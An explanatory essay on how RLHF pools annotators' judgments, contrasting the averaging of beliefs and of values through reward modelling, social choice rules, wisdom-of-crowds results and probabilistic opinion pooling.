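# Averaging beliefs and averaging values in learning from human feedback

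## What is averaged when human feedback is pooled?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a language model's output to adjust the model after its first round of training. In that first round, the model learns to predict how text continues, and it picks up the harmful and biased patterns in its source material along with the useful ones. Developers then ask people, called annotators, to compare pairs of responses, and train the model to produce more of the kind the annotators preferred.

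A feedback dataset may contain judgments from many annotators on many prompts. The standard method pools these judgments, ignoring who gave which label, and developers use them to derive a single score for each response that represents everyone's judgment. This score is a kind of average. Averaging helps in estimation because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but an annotator comparing two responses may not be estimating anything.

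### One label, two kinds of judgment

A belief is a judgment about how things are, often given as a probability, and it can be right or wrong. A value is what a person wants or ranks higher. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. Response A gives the standard maximum for a healthy adult, 4 grams, in one blunt sentence with a warning about liver failure. Response B gives 6 grams, which is too much, after a paragraph of sympathy. The correct dose is a matter of fact, but how blunt the answer should be depends on what a person values.

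Three people label the pair. A nurse who knows the maximum dose picks A even though she finds it cold, because her belief about the dose outweighs her taste in tone. A man with no idea of the dose picks A because he likes short answers, so his label expresses only a value. A third person picks B because they believe the 6-gram figure and like the sympathy. The dataset records two labels for A and one for B.

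A pharmacology textbook would probably change the label for B, but no textbook could show the man who likes short answers that he was wrong to like them. Beliefs and values are not always this easy to separate. A person may favour blunt wording because they think frightened readers are more likely to obey it, and that belief could be false.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes each comparison using a list of quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, coherence, politeness and length, and a list of weights on them that depends on the prompt. For a question that tests knowledge, accuracy far outweighs politeness, and a wrong answer typically loses however polite it is. Two annotators can therefore disagree because they rate a response's accuracy differently, which is a difference of belief, or because they weigh accuracy against politeness differently,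 which is a difference of value. The label records only which response was chosen, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out that reducing a judgment about many qualities to one comparison makes it hard for a model to infer which quality drove the choice.

Some labels may express neither a belief nor a value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators often answer without having a real preference, in which case there is no preference to pool.

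Alignment researchers have mostly not drawn these distinctions. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define "value" and use preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers largely by citation count from work published between 2016 and 2024, so the finding describes well-known work in the field, not the latest. At least one developer, OpenAI, has publicly drawn a similar distinction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's written rules for model behaviour, separates domains with objective success criteria, such as mathematics, from questions with no single agreed answer. OpenAI says that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, but that it does not by itself settle which trade-offs to make on contested questions.

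### From comparisons to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps: annotators judge responses, then developers merge the judgments, fit a reward model to the result, and train the language model against that reward model.

Raters usually choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, by a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Some developers ask for a ranking of several responses and convert it into pairwise comparisons.

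When several people have judged the same pair, developers can keep every label or reduce them to a majority verdict. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent systems use the majority verdict and discard the dissenting labels as noise. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, developers also filter out or downweight the items on which annotators disagree most.

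The reward model is a learned function *r* that gives each response a single score. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten to every score changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising this loss:

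Loss = sum over all comparisons of log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

A comparison adds little to the loss when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and a lot when the rejected one scores higher.

The paracetamol pair has 100 labels, 75 of them for A. If the network were trained on this pair alone, the loss would be smallest when the predicted share for A matched the recorded 75%, which puts A's lead at the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the developers had first reduced the 100 labels to a majority verdict, the only label left would be "A", just as if all 100 had been for A, and the loss would keep falling however large A's lead became. In practice, the lead would stay finite because training stops at some point and the network has to fit many other pairs with the same parameters.

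The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers want high scores, but they also want the policy to stay near its starting point, since the reward model is only a guide to what people prefer. So training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. The number β is the optimisation strength: a larger β makes drift cheaper and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. (Many papers use the letter for the inverse.) For a single prompt, one can set the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero, require the probabilities to sum to one, and read off the best policy:

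optimal policy(y) ∝ starting policy(y) × exp(β × r(y))

Training a real network only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how scores affect behaviour. If the starting policy gives A and B equal chances and β = 1, A's lead of 1.1 makes it three times as likely as B, so the policy answers 75–25, the same split as among the annotators. With β = 5, the ratio is 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to 1, and the policy almost never gives B. The result also depends on the starting policy. If that policy gave A only a 10% chance, β = 1 would raise it to just 25%. Halpern and colleagues warn that with a large β, seemingly minor errors in the scores can cause large shifts in the model's output.

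Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant. They still have to decide whose comparisons to pool and how.

### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley–Terry model is usually read as attributing a 75–25 split to random error. Each response has one true score, and an annotator perceives that score plus an error, then picks whichever response looks better at the time. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the formula above. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) states that RLHF methods assume a ground-truth reward function that human preferences reflect, up to noise. Under this assumption, annotators are interchangeable, and their judgments are like repeated readings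 from the same slightly unreliable scale.

This description fits the dose, which has a right answer that people know imperfectly, so more readings help. Halpern and colleagues also grant that the approach has worked well in practice on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

For the tone, it is unclear what is being averaged, and the pooled data cannot settle it. In one group of 100 annotators, everyone might have the same mild preference for A and pick it three times out of four. In another, 75 people might always pick A and 25 always pick B. Both groups' pooled labels would on average split 75–25, giving the same loss, the same scores and the same policy. A researcher could tell the groups apart by asking each person to repeat the comparison and recording who gave each answer, but pooling discards that record.

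Researchers often call both cases noise. *Preference learning in shades of gray* describes some annotators who favour strict refusals and others who appreciate a helpful redirection, and counts the difference as noise that makes the training signal less reliable. But a person who would give the same answer every time is not noisy in any ordinary sense. According to Coyne, treating disagreement as error makes sense when annotators share a target, such as a fact or the designers' own wishes, but much less sense when they speak for a varied population.

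### The method in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several ingredients in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training, the stage after the first round, and Google (2026) repeats this in its training summary for European regulators. Anthropic pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and adds that Anthropic may train on chats that users rate with the thumbs buttons. For an older generation, Claude 4, Anthropic reported that the vast majority of its training mix for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour was standard chat-based RLHF data.

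OpenAI is vaguer, counting users, human trainers and researchers among the sources of training data for GPT-5.6. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions human-generated text, data the company made with experienced professionals, user interactions from ChatGPT and Codex, and synthetic data from its earlier models. Neither company's public summary gives a rule for merging conflicting labels.

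The other main ingredient is feedback from AI systems that follow written principles. Conitzer and colleagues describe the original version, constitutional AI. Developers show a language model a prompt, a set of principles and two responses marked A and B. They record the probability it assigns to each letter and use it in the reward model's training data in place of a human label. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it at various stages of training. Claude generates training data from the document, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, describes the intended behaviour that the company trains its models towards and evaluates them against.

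None of this removes the aggregation problem. People still have to decide whose principles go into a constitution and which one takes priority when two conflict, so part of the averaging moves from labeling to drafting the constitution, where it is harder to see. Smart and colleagues worry that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges could remove ways for people to contest a model's values.

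### Rules and axioms

An aggregation rule is a function from individual judgments to one collective judgment. Majority vote and taking the mean of several people's probabilities are both aggregation rules. Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons is another, although engineers seldom describe it that way. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses much as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method, would.

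The choice among reasonable voting rules can decide the outcome, even when no voter has made a mistake. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. If each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. If instead the option with the fewest first places, C, is eliminated and its supporters' votes go to their next choices, A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, puts B first.

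When no fact can settle which rule is right, social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, judge rules by axioms, which are conditions a rule should meet whatever judgments people submit. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, give unanimity as an example: if every annotator prefers A to B, the rule must place A above B. Even this weak condition is harder to check for language models than for elections. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks them all, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has seen, based on judgments from annotators who each saw only a few. A rule can therefore satisfy unanimity on the responses in the dataset and violate it on those the language model later writes.

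We can test whether pooling beliefs improves on individual judgment by comparing both with the truth. For a question about paracetamol, we can count how often the pooled answer is closer to the correct dose than a nurse's answer is. Preferences about tone have no correct answer, so a claim that pooling improves on what individuals wanted needs some other justification, perhaps an axiom or an argument that one person's wants can be added to another's. A reward model combines the dose and the tone into a single number.

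## Why does averaging beliefs usually make them more accurate?

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton examined 787 of their entry cards in *Vox Populi* (1907) and reported a median guess of 1,207 lb, against a true weight of 1,198 lb. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and corrected the median to 1,208 lb and the true weight to 1,197 lb. The mean guess, which Galton published only in a later letter, was also 1,197 lb, so it was correct to the nearest pound. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so most visitors were much less accurate than their average.

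One ox proves little, but part of the result would hold for any crowd.

### The squared-error identity

Call the guesses x₁ to xₙ, their mean m and the truth t. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over everyone. The cross term disappears, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and this remains:

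average of (xᵢ − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (xᵢ − m)²

Rearranged, with the last term under its usual name:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for an event that then happens, so the outcome is scored as 1. Their squared errors are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.277. The mean forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.250, which equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts (0.277 − 0.027).

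Since a variance can't be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates, and it is smaller whenever any two people disagree. This holds whether or not people are competent, honest or independent. For Galton's ox, the mean had almost no error, so nearly all of the average squared error (about 62², or 3,800) was variance.

But beating the average member is a modest achievement, and the forecaster who said 0.7 still did better than the mean. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, looked at almost 10,000 rounds of economic forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters. The crowd's mean beat every individual in fewer than 2% of rounds and most individuals in fewer than 70%.

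Recruiting people who disagree more doesn't necessarily make the average more accurate, even though the formula subtracts the variance. If the three forecasters had said 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance would have risen to 0.107, but the average squared error would have risen to 0.357, and the mean would have scored 0.250 as before. Variance and individual error move together, so one can't raise the variance and hold individual error fixed. In the Philadelphia data, Reia and Fontanari found that wider disagreement went with larger crowd errors, presumably because hard questions both spread forecasts out and lead forecasters toward wrong answers.

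### Other ways of scoring a guess

Squared error is only one penalty for being wrong. A similar guarantee holds for any convex penalty, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For such a function f, Jensen's inequality gives

f(average guess) ≤ average of f(guess)

Forecasters often use the logarithmic penalty, −ln(p), where p is the probability they gave to what happened. The three forecasts above receive penalties of 1.204, 0.693 and 0.357, an average of 0.751, while their mean receives 0.693. Absolute error is also convex, but here the mean forecast's error only equals the average error of the three forecasts, because all three were too low. Averaging reduces absolute error only when some guesses fall on each side of the truth.

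Averaging may not help when the penalty for error isn't convex. If half of a group correctly says the maximum daily dose of paracetamol is 4 grams and the other half says 6, the mean is 5. That halves the average squared error, from 2 to 1. But if only the exact figure counts, averaging makes the group less accurate, because half its members were right and the mean is wrong. The arithmetic mean is also only one way to pool probabilities, and other methods can give different answers from the same forecasts.

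### Votes instead of numbers

Annotators comparing two responses choose A or B, and there is no halfway point between those. The corresponding result for votes is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, each voter picks it with the same probability p, and their chances of being right are independent. If p is above one half, a majority of an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. The chance that a majority of n voters is right is the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of

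C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k voters out of n. With p = 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The reason is the law of large numbers: in a big group, the share of correct votes settles near 60%, which is safely above half.

By the same arithmetic, if p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time. When voters are only slightly better than chance, adding more of them improves accuracy slowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority passes 80% accuracy at 17 voters when each is right 60% of the time, but needs 1,771 when each is right 51% of the time. Adding weaker voters can even lower accuracy. A nurse who is right 90% of the time is more accurate alone than in a majority vote with two people who are each right 60% of the time,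 because the trio's majority is right only 79% of the time.

Of the theorem's assumptions, independence fails most often. The encyclopedia's main entry, *Jury Theorems* (2021), points out that secret ballots stop voters from copying each other, but people who never meet can still see the same evidence. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera, nearly every juror will be wrong, and a larger jury will be even more likely to reach the wrong verdict. The entry describes a revised theorem that allows for this. Under its assumptions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling set by how often the shared circumstances favour the truth. If those circumstances favour the truth in nine cases out of ten and mislead in the tenth, even a million voters are right only about 90% of the time.

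### Errors that people share

For numerical guesses, we can write the ceiling down exactly. Suppose each person's error has variance σ² across questions, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so for the mean of n guesses:

variance of the mean's error = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

When ρ is zero, this variance is σ²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. When ρ is 0.3, averaging ten people brings the variance down to 0.37σ² and averaging a thousand brings it to 0.3007σ², but it never falls below 0.3σ². Averaging an unlimited number of such people reduces the variance only as much as averaging between three and four independent ones. If everyone is also off by the same amount b in the same direction, the expected squared error rises by b², however many people are averaged. Such a shared bias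 could come from a misleading textbook or from annotators who all mistake confident prose for accuracy.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured ρ using language models, which make it easy to collect many answers. They asked each of 15 open-weight models 529 rough-estimation questions, about 350 times per question, and scored the answers by how many orders of magnitude they were off. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.906, so thirty answers carried as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical model's error by 1.7%. If the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

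When copies of a model debated for three rounds, the spread of estimates within a team fell by 93% but the shared error didn't change, so the copies mostly converged on the same wrong number. Mixing different models helped a little, because their errors were only partly correlated (0.591 between two different models). But no mixture was more accurate than the best single model in the pool.

Majority votes among language models run into the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large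 Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more alike. This matters now that developers use AI judges in place of some annotators.

### Recovering a correct minority answer

Sometimes only a minority knows the answer. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help here, since both sides are about equally confident.

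Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" method then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their reasoning starts from two possible worlds. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60% of people vote yes, while in the other it is the capital and 90% vote yes. People know both percentages but not which world they live in, so each treats their own answer as evidence. If they initially consider the two worlds equally likely, then by Bayes' rule someone who leans yes gives the 90% world a probability of 0.6 and predicts 78% yes votes, while someone who leans no gives it a probability of 0.2 and predicts 66%. In the real world, the average prediction is about 73%, but the actual yes vote is 60%,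 so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On the general knowledge questions, people mostly predicted votes close to an even split, so their predictions gave the method little information for correcting the majority vote.

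The method still depends on what the group knows. Comparing votes with predictions won't produce the right answer if nobody has heard of Harrisburg or if the available evidence is misleading. The method also requires asking the second question, which a standard preference comparison does not include.

### Recent forecasting crowds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts and others forecasters with strong track records. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But the medians were no more accurate than forecasts that simply extended existing trends.

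Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, ran a similar test with 15 language models that could not search the web. The cleanest data come from 94 prediction-market questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. Douven used the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better. The plain mean of the models' probabilities scored 0.313, worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% to every question. The mean still did at least as well as the models did on average, as the identity requires, but their average score was also worse than 0.250.

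Douven then fitted a weight for each model on 160 earlier questions, which brought the score down to 0.241. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the pooled forecast. The size of a weight had little to do with the model's accuracy and more to do with how much its errors differed from the others'. Fitting such weights requires knowing the outcomes of past questions, and the test included only 94 questions.

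Discussion can improve on averaging. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) showed small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 14 photographs of a jar and asked how many plastic disks it held. On a logarithmic scale, the average squared error was 0.230 for individual models and 0.195 for the mean of a group of three. When the three talked until they agreed on a number, the error fell to 0.164. Averaging can only remove the variance of existing guesses, but discussion can change the guesses. Groups made of copies of one model gained nothing from talking, which fits what Fortuna and Bertalanič found about debate.

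### Taking the truth out of the identity

Nothing in the algebra required t to be the truth. For any number c at all,

average of (xᵢ − c)² = (m − c)² + variance of the positions

The right-hand side is smallest when c equals m, so the mean is the point with the least average squared distance to the group's positions, whether those are guesses about an ox or preferences about tone.

Suppose three people say how blunt an answer about paracetamol should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and they choose 1, 1 and 10. The mean is 4, which nobody chose. Its average squared distance from the three answers is 18, compared with 27 for the median, which is 1. But if we add up absolute distances instead, the median's total is 9 and the mean's is 12. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that in general the mean minimises squared distances and the median minimises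 absolute ones. Neither property depends on there being a correct answer. Galton's reason for preferring the median didn't depend on the ox's true weight either. He preferred it because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low.

Weighing the ox showed that the mean guess was right and the median was 11 lb out. There is no comparable test for bluntness, where a mean of 4 is a particular kind of compromise and the algebra doesn't show that it is more accurate than 1 or 10.

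Condorcet's theorem also depends on one option being objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a book chapter also titled *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. They note that the wording of a question can decide whether the assumption holds. Asking British voters whether they preferred to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership was better for the country is at least framed as a question with a right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have right answers, but if some do, the theorem could apply to votes on them.

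Pooled wishes do estimate one fact, the average wish in the population the annotators come from, and a larger random sample of annotators makes that estimate more precise. But the man who likes short answers wasn't trying to guess that average.

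## Which way of averaging probabilities is right?

If one forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% and another at 90%, the arithmetic mean is 70%, but two other standard pooling rules give 75% and 90%. We can't use the squared-error identity to choose between these answers, because it compares the mean only with the individual forecasts.

### Three formulas

All three rules assign probabilities to possible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might turn out, as detailed as the question requires. For tomorrow's weather, the worlds might be "rain", "snow" and "dry". An event such as "rain or snow" is a set of worlds, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those worlds. P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities of n people, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that are never negative and sum to one.

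Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic average of people's probabilities for an event A:

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

Geometric pooling takes the weighted geometric average for each world ω, then rescales by a constant c so that the results sum to one:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without averaging them, and also rescales:

P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × … × Pₙ(ω)

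The extra factor P₀ corrects for what everyone knew at the start. It drops out if all the worlds were equally likely before anyone saw any evidence.

For a yes-or-no question, the last two rules are easier to follow in odds, which here are the probability of rain divided by the probability of no rain. A 50% forecast has odds of 1, and a 90% forecast has odds of 9. Geometric pooling with equal weights takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is 3, or 75%. Multiplicative pooling takes their product, which is 9, or 90%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that geometric pooling is ordinary averaging of the logarithm of the odds.

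With equal weights and an even starting point, the rules give:

| Two forecasts | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 70% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 1% and 50% | 26% | 9% | 1% |

If the first forecaster in the last row had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would hardly change, but the geometric pool would fall to about 1%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* suggests that this sensitivity to low probabilities may explain why geometric pooling has typically done better than linear pooling on real forecasts. Plain averaging still often beats more elaborate methods, which tend to overfit.

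### What only linear pooling can do

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that, with more than two possible worlds, linear pooling rules are the only ones that meet two conditions. Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for an event to depend only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the group to adopt the individuals' probabilities if they are all the same.

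The core of the argument is short. Let x be the list of individual probabilities for rain, y the list for snow, and G the function that turns such a list into a group probability. Since the probabilities of separate events add up,

G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y)

Even if we allow each event its own G, the functions must all be the same. If everyone gives snow a probability of zero, then by unanimity the group does too, so "rain or snow" must get the same group probability as "rain". The only functions that satisfy the equation and never go negative are weighted sums, and unanimity makes the weights sum to one. The argument doesn't work with only two worlds, where geometric pooling also meets both conditions as long as nobody is certain.

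Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give two practical reasons to want eventwise independence. A committee can deal with one event at a time, and nobody can change its probability for snow by adding hail to the agenda. Geometric pooling doesn't prevent this. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, describe two people who both give "no rain" 50%. One thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling geometrically over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises "no rain" to 51.5%, while pooling over just rain and no rain leaves it at 50%.

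Linear pooling requires each person's weight to be the same for every event, so a group can't give its hail expert more weight only on questions about hail.

### Pooling before or after the evidence

A more serious problem appears when the group gets new evidence. Suppose two people give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. They then see a barometer fall, which is four times as likely before rain as before a dry day. By Bayes' rule, each person should multiply their odds of rain by 4.

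If the group pools linearly first, it starts at 0.5, and the barometer moves it to 0.80. If the two people update first, they move to 0.973 and 0.308, and the average is 0.64. The people and the evidence are the same in both cases, so anyone who controls when the group hears about the barometer can choose whether its final probability is 0.64 or 0.80.

Geometric pooling gives 0.80 either way. Pooling first gives even odds, which the barometer raises to 4. Updating first gives odds of 36 and 4/9, whose geometric mean is also 4. To see why this always works, write L(ω) for how likely the evidence is in world ω. Apart from rescaling, the two procedures give:

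pool, then update: P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L

update, then pool: (P₁L)^w₁ × … × (PₙL)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ × … × Pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights sum to one, so the two lines are equal. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) also reports a converse. Some rules set a world's group probability using only the individual probabilities for that world, apart from rescaling. Among these, only geometric pooling has the property for all graded evidence, such as a barometer reading.

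Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this rules out linear pooling. In their view, someone who expected the evidence has shown better judgment and should get more weight afterwards. The adjustment, which they cite from Raiffa (1968), is to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the evidence, then rescale the weights. If the barometer falls before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, the first person gave the fall a probability of 0.74 and the second gave it 0.26. With those weights, updating first gives 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308, which is 0.80. So a group can make linear pooling consistent, but it has to keep track of the probability each person gave to every piece of evidence.

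### When two forecasts of 80% make 94%

The barometer was public, but people often have evidence that others lack. Suppose two forecasters start from an even prior, see independent evidence, and each arrive at a 0.8 probability of rain. Each one's evidence must favour rain by 4 to 1. Together they favour it by 16 to 1, so someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 0.94. Multiplicative pooling gives this answer. Linear and geometric pooling both give 0.8 because they preserve unanimity. Preserving it is a mistake here because neither forecaster had taken the other's evidence into account.

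Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules give the same result whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards.

The factor P₀ matters a great deal when the prior odds aren't even. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, which is odds of 1/9. Suppose two forecasters know this, and independent private evidence brings each of them to 40%, or odds of 2/3. Each forecaster's evidence has multiplied the odds by 6, so the combined odds are 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or 80%. Multiplying the two forecasts without P₀ would give only 31%, less than either forecast, because it counts Phoenix's dry climate twice. For n forecasters with a shared prior p, making P₀ proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹ corrects this by leaving one copy of the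 prior in the product.

We can't tell from the forecasts alone which rule to use. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and each of two forecasters sees one flip land heads. Each correctly reports a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. The right group probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips of that coin.

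### Why averages are underconfident

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other figure. An average of calibrated forecasts is usually not calibrated. Suppose the two forecasters with independent evidence always say either 0.8 or 0.2, and each is calibrated. Their average is 0.8 only when both say 0.8, and it rains on 94% of those days. When their average is 0.2, it rains 6% of the time. Satopää and colleagues credit Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) with the general result that such averages are underconfident.

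Each forecaster stays close to the prior because they know only part of the evidence, and averaging preserves that caution even though the group knows more. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a second reason why averages are not extreme enough. Someone whose probability should be 0.98 has much more room to err downwards than upwards, so random errors pull the mean towards 0.5. This effect doesn't apply to the median.

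The usual remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast closer to 0 or 1. One version, which *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* discusses, raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than one:

extremized odds = (geometric mean of the odds)^d

For two forecasts of 80%, d = 1 gives 80%, d = 1.5 gives 89% and d = 2 gives 94%. So with an even prior, geometric and multiplicative pooling use the same formula, with d equal to 1 for geometric pooling and to the number of forecasters for multiplicative pooling.

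How far to push an average probability towards the nearer extreme, 0 or 1, depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää and colleagues model each forecaster as seeing part of a common pool of information. The average needs no push if everyone sees the same part, and a large one if no parts overlap. When forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push is more likely to help than to hurt. The researchers expect larger pushes to suit big, diverse and expert groups, and smaller ones to suit people who work closely together.

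But extremizing can push the average in the wrong direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue that forecasts should move away from the base rate. In Phoenix, two independent forecasts of 40% should combine to make 80%, but a rule that pushes forecasts away from one half would take them below 40%. The case for extremizing is also weaker, and can reverse, when the forecasters share information that the person pooling their forecasts lacks. The published version of the paper, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, reports tests on several public datasets. The method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. Extremizing also requires someone to choose d, and a value that suited past questions may not suit new ones.

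### A fair summary or a best estimate

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, because it can represent the members' opinions fairly, but not epistemically, because it doesn't properly combine the evidence behind those opinions. To combine evidence, they recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and multiplicative pooling when everyone's information is private and independent, apart from shared background knowledge. If some members share information that others lack, the group needs a more complicated rule.

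Elkin and Pettigrew argue for linear pooling on the grounds that, for any group forecast that isn't a linear pool, there is an alternative that every member expects to be more accurate. This is true, but members form those expectations without one another's evidence. When two people independently put the chance of rain at 0.8, both expect 0.8 to be the most accurate group forecast. But it rains on 94% of such days, so a forecast of 0.94 has an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.075 for 0.8. Elkin and Pettigrew recommend their argument for cases where members must be able to endorse the group's figure, such as a company board whose legal liability depends on what it believed. That sounds more like a procedural justification than a rival epistemic one.

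Geometric pooling also has limits as a way of combining evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same uniform prior about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, so their combined opinion should have a single peak at 50%. The linear pool has two peaks, one near 70% and one near 30%. The geometric pool peaks in the right place, but it is the opinion of someone who has seen only 50 heads in 100 flips, so it loses half the evidence. With 50 such people, it would keep only a fiftieth of the evidence.

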